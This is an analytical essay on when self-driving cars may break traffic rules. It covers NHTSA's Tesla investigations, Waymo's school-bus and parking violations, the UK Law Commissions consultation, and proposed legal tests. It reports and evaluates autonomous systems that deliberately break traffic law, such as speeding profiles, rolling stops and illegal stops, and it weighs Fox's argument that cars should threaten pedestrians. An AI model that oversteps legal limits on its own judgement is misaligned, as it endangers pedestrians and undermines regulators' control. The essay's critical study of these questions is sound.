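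| Went through a red light, or did not stay stopped at one | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way up a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turning lane, or turned from a lane for going straight on | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The rows overlap, because some owners complained of more than one failure.

Most of these incidents look like malfunctions, since nobody gains from a car that turns into oncoming traffic and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing that behaviour. The red-light cases are slightly less clear, because in some of the crashes the car had apparently stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the problem was repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that junction.

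Investigators could distinguish a misreading from a decision by checking which colour the car detected. Some owners complained that the screen showed the wrong colour for the traffic light. If the screen showed green when the light was red, the car had misread the signal. If it showed red and the car went anyway, the software had responded wrongly to correct information, and somebody may have chosen that behaviour or allowed the software to learn it. NHTSA said it would examine how well the system detects, displays and responds to signals, which is the evidence needed to tell the two cases apart.

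But the agency wanted the evidence for a different purpose. Because Full Self-Driving requires a human supervisor, the agency holds the driver "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. Its investigation therefore focuses on whether the car's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision" by giving the driver too little warning or time to stop them.

NHTSA's test can reverse the usual ranking by treating an accidental breach as worse than a deliberate one, because it considers whether the driver can intervene. A car that swerves over a double yellow line without warning gives its driver no chance to do so, even though Tesla did not intend the swerve. A car that creeps through a stop sign because its owner switched that function on does what the owner expects, and he can brake. This ranking makes sense for someone supervising the car, but the test does less for a pedestrian at the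 junction, who has not chosen the setting and can't reach the brake.

By early December 2025, the number of incidents NHTSA had found had grown to at least 80, and the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions. It later extended the deadline for answers to 23 February 2026, after Tesla said it needed more time to go through thousands of records.

### The fast setting

The month the investigation opened, Tesla brought back a driving profile called Mad Max. It drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next profile down, and some owners reported that it took their cars over the speed limit. NHTSA said it was in touch with Tesla about the profile and repeated that the person behind the wheel was responsible for obeying the law.

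The Mad Max profile is plainly a deliberate choice by both Tesla, which wrote it, and the owner, who selected it. A driver can also speed with cruise control, but he chooses the speed himself and knows how far over the limit he is. With Mad Max, the owner chooses only a style of driving, and Tesla's software sets the speed. If the software will exceed the limit whenever the road is clear enough, the profile is a coded exception like the rolling stop.

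NHTSA could treat the profile as a defect, as it did the rolling stop. It would have to show an unreasonable risk, however, and the risk of speeding depends on where the car does it. On a motorway where everyone is doing 10 mph over the limit, a car that does the same may be safer than a slower one, and police usually leave such drivers alone. On a street with parked cars and children, driving 10 mph over the limit is far more dangerous. An agency that looks only at risk would therefore have to examine where the profile speeds and by how much, while one that objected to planned violations as such would only have to show that Tesla had planned the speeding.

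Robotaxis have no supervising driver to consider. On 23 September 2026, somebody petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis for speeding past schools when a lower limit applied, and supplied links to three videos. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA estimated that it covered 1,000 vehicles, Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year, and listed four incidents without a crash. Federal law gives the agency 120 days to decide on a petition, in this case until 21 January 2027, but it often takes longer.

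A video of a car doing 30 mph past a school can't show why it was going that fast. The car may have failed to read the sign or not registered that the lower limit applied at that hour. Tesla may have allowed a margin over every posted limit and forgotten to remove it near schools, or it may have decided to keep it there. A car that missed the lower limit would normally travel at varying speeds, most often the road's ordinary limit. A margin would repeatedly produce the school limit plus a fixed amount, and only Tesla's own records could show whether keeping it near schools was an oversight or a decision. No passenger has a foot near the brake in any of these cases, so NHTSA's question about Full Self-Driving, whether a driver had time to step in, doesn't apply.

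The remedy would probably be the same whether the company programmed the violation deliberately or by mistake. NHTSA can press the company to recall the software or order it to, and the company then corrects every car over the internet. Carmakers face fines under federal safety law mainly for hiding defects or being slow to recall them, which they can do whether or not the defect was deliberate. Intention can still matter indirectly, because a company that deliberately wrote the exception can't claim that it needed months to discover it.

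### When the company already knows

A malfunction is judged differently once the company knows about it. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had passed school buses stopped for children. Several of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, and in December it recalled the software.

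After the district's letter, Waymo decided to keep its cars driving even though some of them would probably pass school buses. Nobody at the company had decided that the cars should do that. Waymo had a serious argument for keeping them on the road, because they crash less than people do. The British consultation cites the company's own peer-reviewed research, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. If taxis with human drivers had replaced the robotaxis, other people might have been hurt. But the district had asked for a pause only at certain hours, which would have given up much less of that benefit than a full pause.

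California has made it harder for a company to say that it didn't know its cars were breaking traffic rules. State law used to assume that a moving car had a driver who could take a ticket. In September 2025 police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026 officers in such cases have been able to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which it must pass on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but the department licenses driverless fleets and can suspend a permit, as it did in 2023 with Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors.

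An officer can write a notice without deciding whether the car misread a sign or followed an instruction. The difference can become clear later from the accumulated notices. Fifty notices for different mistakes would suggest an imperfect driver, while fifty for the same illegal U-turn would show that the company had either chosen the maneuver or left a fault unrepaired. After the first few notices, the company could not claim that it was unaware of the U-turns. American courts use patterns in much the same way when they decide whether discrimination was an employer's standard practice. Here, the pattern is stronger evidence of what the company knew than of what it originally intended.

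Parking offers the clearest example of a driverless fleet breaking the rules and paying for it. A parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner, so San Francisco could ticket Waymo without a new law. The company's cars received 589 parking tickets in the city in 2024, about 49 a month, for a total of $65,065. Between January 2025 and July 2026 they received 8,309, about 437 a month, which would have cost roughly $900,000 at the same average of $110 a ticket. Waymo's fleet grew a great deal over this period, so the increase does not show that each car parked worse.

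Some of the tickets are probably mistakes, such as a car that overlooked a street-cleaning sign. Others follow from a choice. Waymo said in early 2025 that its cars sometimes stop briefly in a commercial loading zone to let a passenger out, when the alternative is a busy main road or a spot far from the passenger's destination. This is a coded exception, because the car consistently chooses one kind of illegal stop over a lawful but worse one. There is a reasonable case for it, since a passenger is safer stepping out into a loading bay than into traffic, though it inconveniences a delivery driver who finds the bay occupied.

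Companies with human drivers have deliberately broken traffic rules for decades. Couriers in New York double-park because they could not otherwise deliver, and the city runs a programme that reduces delivery firms' fines if they give up the right to contest their tickets. Officials agreed to this knowing that the firms would keep breaking the rule. Double-parking remains illegal, but for the largest offenders the fine works much like a fee.

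San Francisco has no such agreement with Waymo, but its tickets have a similar effect. Each ticket covers one car at one kerb, and the fine is generally the same for the company's eight-thousandth offence as for its first. A resident who forgets to move his car on street-cleaning day pays the same fine.

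## When would a coded exception to a traffic rule be justified?

Waymo decides for itself when a passenger's safety justifies a parking ticket, and San Francisco fines the company. A government could instead decide in advance which exceptions software may contain. In 2018 two independent law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, were reviewing the law on self-driving cars for the UK government. They asked the public whether a car's maker should be allowed to program it to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit slightly, or edge through pedestrians blocking its way.

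Even simple traffic rules are hard to turn into code. The Commissions described an American experiment in which someone drove for just over an hour at the speed limit while a computer recorded the car's speed. Researchers gave the recording to 52 programmers and asked each to write software that counted the speeding offences. The programs' counts ranged from 0 to 932. Some programmers had been told to apply the letter of the law and others its intent, but they also differed over how much leeway to allow and when one offence ended and the next began. Drivers and police officers settle such questions by common sense, but a programmer has to settle them beforehand, even for a car that is supposed to obey every rule.

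The Commissions received 178 responses, from carmakers, insurers, lawyers, police officers, safety groups and private individuals. Their analysis, published in June 2019, gives these results for the three exceptions:

| Proposed exception | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 56% in favour |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 52% in favour |
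| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 37% in favour |
| Exceed the speed limit within the margin police allow | 123 | Split down the middle |
| Edge through pedestrians, with some chance of injury | 125 | About 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour |

Support for mounting the pavement was lowest when the only gain was smoother traffic. The percentages are a poor measure of public opinion, though, because the respondents chose to take part and many represented an industry or a cause.

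The RAC, a British motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists in January 2019 and found much more support for speeding. Sixty-eight per cent would let a self-driving car exceed the limit within the police margin if it helped to keep traffic flowing. The figure rose to 75 per cent if speeding avoided sharp braking at the start of a lower limit, and to 85 per cent if it was in the interests of safety, as when a car overtakes quickly to avoid a collision. But the RAC asked people to assume in each case that speeding would bring the benefit, which many safety groups disputed. It also polled only motorists, although pedestrians would bear much of the risk.

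### The margin above the speed limit

British police guidelines generally advise officers to issue a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10 per cent plus 2 mph. That is 35 mph where the limit is 30, and 79 mph where it is 70. This is only an enforcement tolerance, so driving at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone is still an offence, and officers keep some discretion over how to deal with it.

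The Commissions gave three reasons for letting software use the margin. Extra speed might get an overtaking car out of danger, prevent sharp braking at a sign for a lower limit, or help traffic flow. They also raised a possible argument that, for consistency, self-driving cars should be treated like human drivers.

The argument from consistency is weaker than it looks. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, replied that tolerances concern enforcement and "do not permit driving above the speed limit". A driver who does 34 mph has broken the law, even if nobody punishes him. A carmaker allowed to program its cars to do 34 mph would have a right that ordinary drivers don't have.

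The reasons for the tolerance also apply much better to people than to software. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, said it allowed for inaccurate old speedometers and short periods of inattention. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) added that police equipment has a margin of error and that officers want to concentrate on serious offenders. A computer can monitor its speed continuously, without lapses in attention. PACTS would still forgive small, brief overshoots, for example where the gradient changes. It would accept a car that is programmed to drive at 30 mph and drifts to 31, but not one programmed to drive at 34.

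Transport Systems Catapult, a transport research agency, predicted that a coded tolerance would "effectively become the new limit" as companies competed to make their cars attractive. Charles Fox, who studies how self-driving cars and pedestrians interact, reported informal conversations in which a carmaker known for an assertive, masculine brand showed some interest in cars that behaved that way. That is only an anecdote, but Tesla has since offered a driving profile called Mad Max.

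A few miles an hour can matter a great deal to a pedestrian. If two cars doing 30 and 35 mph brake equally hard from the same point, the faster one is still travelling at 18 mph where the slower one stops. Driving at 35 mph instead of 30 saves less than a minute and a half on a five-mile journey.

Supporters of a coded tolerance worried about self-driving cars driving more slowly than the traffic around them. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, said that differences in speed between vehicles going the same way can contribute to collisions, and that it was arguably reasonable to let automated cars go slightly over the limit in mixed traffic. Zurich Insurance pointed to the A9, a main road in Scotland, where it said safety had improved after heavy lorries were allowed to do 50 mph instead of 40. But those lorries had a new legal limit, so their record is a reason to consider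 changing a limit that causes dangerous differences in speed, not to let each manufacturer decide how far to exceed it.

Emergencies need a different answer. Amey, an infrastructure company, imagined a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down vehicle appears ahead in the outside lane. Accelerating past the lorry might prevent a crash. Goodwin called the idea that speeding makes overtaking safer a "folk myth", and PACTS said the software should avoid getting into such situations. Usually the car could brake and drop back behind the lorry, but another vehicle may have closed the gap. If speeding up is the only way to avoid a collision, the police margin is irrelevant, because a car that must reach 82 mph has as good a reason as one that needs only 78.

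Avoiding sharp braking is also a poor reason to code in a tolerance for speeding, because a car that has data on where a lower limit begins can slow down before it gets there.

### Ambulances, children and crowds

In England, an 1835 law forbids people to drive wilfully on a footpath and contains no explicit exceptions. A 1988 law that prohibits much of the same conduct excuses drivers who were saving life, putting out a fire or dealing with "any other like emergency". Courts have rarely had to interpret that phrase, because prosecutors use their discretion not to charge people who had a good reason.

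The strongest case for mounting the pavement is to let an ambulance through. On a narrow street full of traffic, a car that doesn't put two wheels on an empty pavement could delay the ambulance for minutes. The car can also move very slowly, so it can stop if anyone steps out. A trade body for bus and coach operators suggested a limit of about 5 km/h (3 mph). Carmakers' representatives accepted the exception as a last resort until emergency vehicles could warn cars electronically from further away.

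A coded exception for swerving onto the pavement at speed is much harder to defend. The Commissions imagined a child who runs into the road too suddenly for the car to stop. They thought no prosecutor would charge a human driver who swerved onto an apparently empty pavement, and that failing to swerve might count as careless or dangerous driving. Yet some developers wanted their cars never to leave the road. One person compared the cars to trams, which nobody expects to leave the rails to avoid someone.

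Transport Systems Catapult also favoured a ban. It cited research suggesting that swerving would very rarely be the best response in a 30 mph zone, and warned that the car's sensors might miss someone coming out of a garden. A ban would also reassure everyone who uses the pavement. A ban could therefore be the better rule for a whole fleet, even though it would be the wrong choice for a few children. That depends on how often a car would mistake an occupied pavement for an empty one, which may change as sensors improve.

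The Metropolitan Police wanted self-driving cars to obey every relevant law and leave any rule-breaking to a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is qualified to take over. That could work when an ambulance approaches from behind, but not when a child runs into the road, because there is no time to hand over control. It also can't work in a driverless taxi, which has nobody to take over.

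Fox gave the strongest support for edging through pedestrians. He used game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when the outcome depends on what others do. He argued that if people know a car will always give way, they will step in front of it whenever they like and it will never get anywhere. In one trial, pedestrians deliberately obstructed driverless minibuses about once every three hours. Fox concluded that a car must pose a "credible threat" to hit people or impose some other penalty on them, though it would hardly ever have to carry out the threat.

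Many respondents found this shocking. But Fox's argument doesn't require a threat of injury, since any sufficiently unpleasant consequence would work. To provoke debate, the consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety suggested increasingly strident alarms or spraying water ahead of the car. It also distinguished edging forward to encourage people to move from deliberately letting the car touch them. A threat of injury is especially unfair to people who can't respond to it, such as a blind pedestrian who doesn't see the car or a casualty lying in the road. Creeping forward at walking pace and stopping short of contact seems defensible, provided the car can do so reliably.

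### Existing duties or publicly set goals?

Answering these questions one at a time would take too long, so researchers have looked for a general test. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, developed one with colleagues at Ford. Ford's corporate policy is to always follow the law, and the team began by asking whether that policy should apply to automated cars.

The paper that came out of this work, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), argues that American law already provides the answer. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which sometimes requires them to depart from a traffic rule. In California, a driver must swerve as well as brake if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A Texas court has said that a driver commits no offence by leaving the lane when that is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch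 or a stray cyclist.

Under their test, a car may break an explicit traffic rule only if four conditions hold:

- Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe.
- The car can't avoid the collision while obeying the rules.
- The car predicts that following the rule would cause greater harm.
- Breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to another road user.

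The software would plan about ten seconds ahead and keep a minimum distance from everyone else. If it predicted a collision, it would first look for a lawful path that kept all those distances. Failing that, it would look for a lawful path that came too close only to the person or object it was about to hit. If neither path existed, it would consider breaking a traffic rule, but only if it could return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.

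Tesla's rolling stop fails this test because no collision was imminent. So does keeping up with speeding traffic. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said there was no legal basis for an automated car to speed just because people do.

The test draws on the defence of necessity. Israel's Supreme Court refused to let officials use that defence as the basis for standing directives to interrogators. The court's objection is weaker for a coded traffic exception because the car is not allowed to endanger a bystander to save someone else, whereas an interrogator deliberately hurts the suspect.

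That protection for bystanders has a drawback, because the test counts any collision as harm, however minor. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car could avoid her only by crossing the centre line and scraping an oncoming lorry. Under the test, the car would have to stay in its lane and brake, even if it was likely to kill her. Gerdes defends this on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict how a crash will turn out, and that the lorry driver has done nothing wrong. This is persuasive when both collisions could be serious, but much less so when the choice is between risking a person's life and scratching a lorry's paint.

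Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, doubt that any set of rules can cover every situation a car will meet, or that a car can learn the values behind the rules from examples of driving. They propose that governments, after consulting the public, write an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions by what society values, with safety first. The car would take the highest-scoring action, even if that meant breaking a traffic rule. Officials could revise the formula as evidence from the roads came in.

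This would deal with the objection that private companies have no authority to rewrite traffic law. It would also stop owners from choosing a more selfish setting, an idea that Reed and colleagues reject. But they don't supply a formula, and writing one would be difficult because somebody has to decide how much danger to accept to avoid delay. Safety can't be the only consideration, because, as the technology company Mobileye told the Commissions, the safest vehicle "never leaves the garage".

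A formula that only added up time could give strange results. On the invented figures used earlier, each rolling stop takes nearly thirteen seconds of life from other people on average and saves everyone in the car three seconds. The formula would therefore make a car with four people stop but let a car with five roll through. Officials could prevent this by giving more weight to deaths, or by scoring lawful behaviour for its own sake. They would then have to defend those numbers to a public that, judging by the mock jurors, dislikes seeing a price on lives.

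An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 was less specific. According to Reed and colleagues, its fourth recommendation called for careful consideration of when automated cars might be allowed not to follow traffic rules. They also take it to imply a need for transparency, so that a manufacturer can explain what a car did. Reed and two of his co-authors helped write the group's report, so their proposal builds on the recommendation rather than independently supporting it.

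### A van on a double line

The proposals are easier to compare in a single case. A delivery van has stopped in a narrow street with a solid double line down the middle, and a driverless car comes up behind it. The opposite lane is clear, but the car would have to cross the line to pass the van.

If the traffic code lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let the car treat the van as an obstruction and go round it when it is reasonably safe. This involves judgement but breaks no rule. If the code has no such exception, they would have the car wait, because waiting won't cause a collision. They think a developer who finds this foolish should raise it with the regulator, which they consider more transparent than letting programmers choose which laws their cars follow.

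Suppose a child runs out from in front of the van before the car has stopped. If braking isn't enough and the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the line regardless of the code's rules on obstructions. If a car is coming the other way, it must stay on its own side and brake as hard as it can. It also shouldn't swerve into a space it can't see, since D'Amato and colleagues warn that a court could call that negligent.

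Under the proposal from Reed and colleagues, the car would handle all these situations by weighing the danger of crossing against the danger and delay of staying put. Depending on the weights officials had chosen, it might wait behind the van if it was alone but cross if ten cars were queuing behind it. It could do this even where the code made no exception for obstructions. This is more flexible, but the car would be harder for other people to predict.

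Reed and colleagues stress that road users need to be able to predict what automated cars will do. They cite research by Noah Goodall, who found that such cars were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind. He thought this was probably partly because of where and when they stopped at junctions. The finding doesn't show that the stops the law requires caused the crashes. A defender of rolling stops might still argue that a full stop at an empty junction can surprise the driver behind, but a car that fails to stop can surprise a pedestrian, who is much easier to hurt.

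The European group's recommendation would leave public authorities to consider whether a stopped van is a good enough reason to cross the line, and the manufacturer would need records to explain the car's decision. Singapore had begun similar work by 2019. Its guidance ranked safety above traffic flow and gave the example of a car crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked vehicle.

Engineers can write such rankings into software. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance so that a car can break a less important one when it can't obey them all. Avoiding a collision would rank above staying behind a line, so the car could cross the line to avoid hitting the child. That ranking doesn't justify crossing the line to pass the van, because the car can avoid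 a collision by waiting. It should cross only if keeping traffic moving also ranks above staying behind the line, and a programmer could put those two in either order.

For a company acting on its own, the test from Gerdes and his colleagues is the best of these because it relies on duties that courts already recognise. It is too strict for recurring problems such as stopped vans, but those are common enough for lawmakers to deal with openly, and lawmakers could give human drivers the same exception. The RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, told the Commissions that any debate about when to depart from the strict rules should cover people as well as machines. Reed and colleagues' formula seems more useful where the law already leaves room for judgement, such as in how much space to give a wobbling cyclist, than for overruling a plain prohibition.

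### Who would people trust to decide?

The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops held separately for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Participants wanted the government, not the industry, to set the safety benchmark for automated cars. They distrusted information directly from manufacturers and preferred independent checks. Reed, who had already argued that governments should set the goals, was one of the report's four authors.

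The workshops were about safety standards in general, but the findings matter for coded exceptions. Participants mostly described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and did not naturally think in terms of casualty statistics. They did trust data on real-world safety when asked what evidence they would want. A company that defended its rolling stops with a good crash record would therefore address only part of their concern. Many of the non-drivers said they felt unsafe on the road, which is another reason not to treat the RAC's poll of motorists as the public's view.

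The Law Commissions thought it impossible to write precise rules for every situation. They encouraged the UK government to consider a forum in which developers and regulators would discuss how road rules apply to self-driving cars, including when a car may cross a white line or mount the pavement. One model was an independently chaired working group that would report to the public and to a wide range of interest groups. Jacob Hardy, an individual respondent, worried that regulators who rewrote rules together with developers might end up serving the industry. Publishing the group's findings would offer some protection, but pedestrians would also need a say before the group reached those findings.
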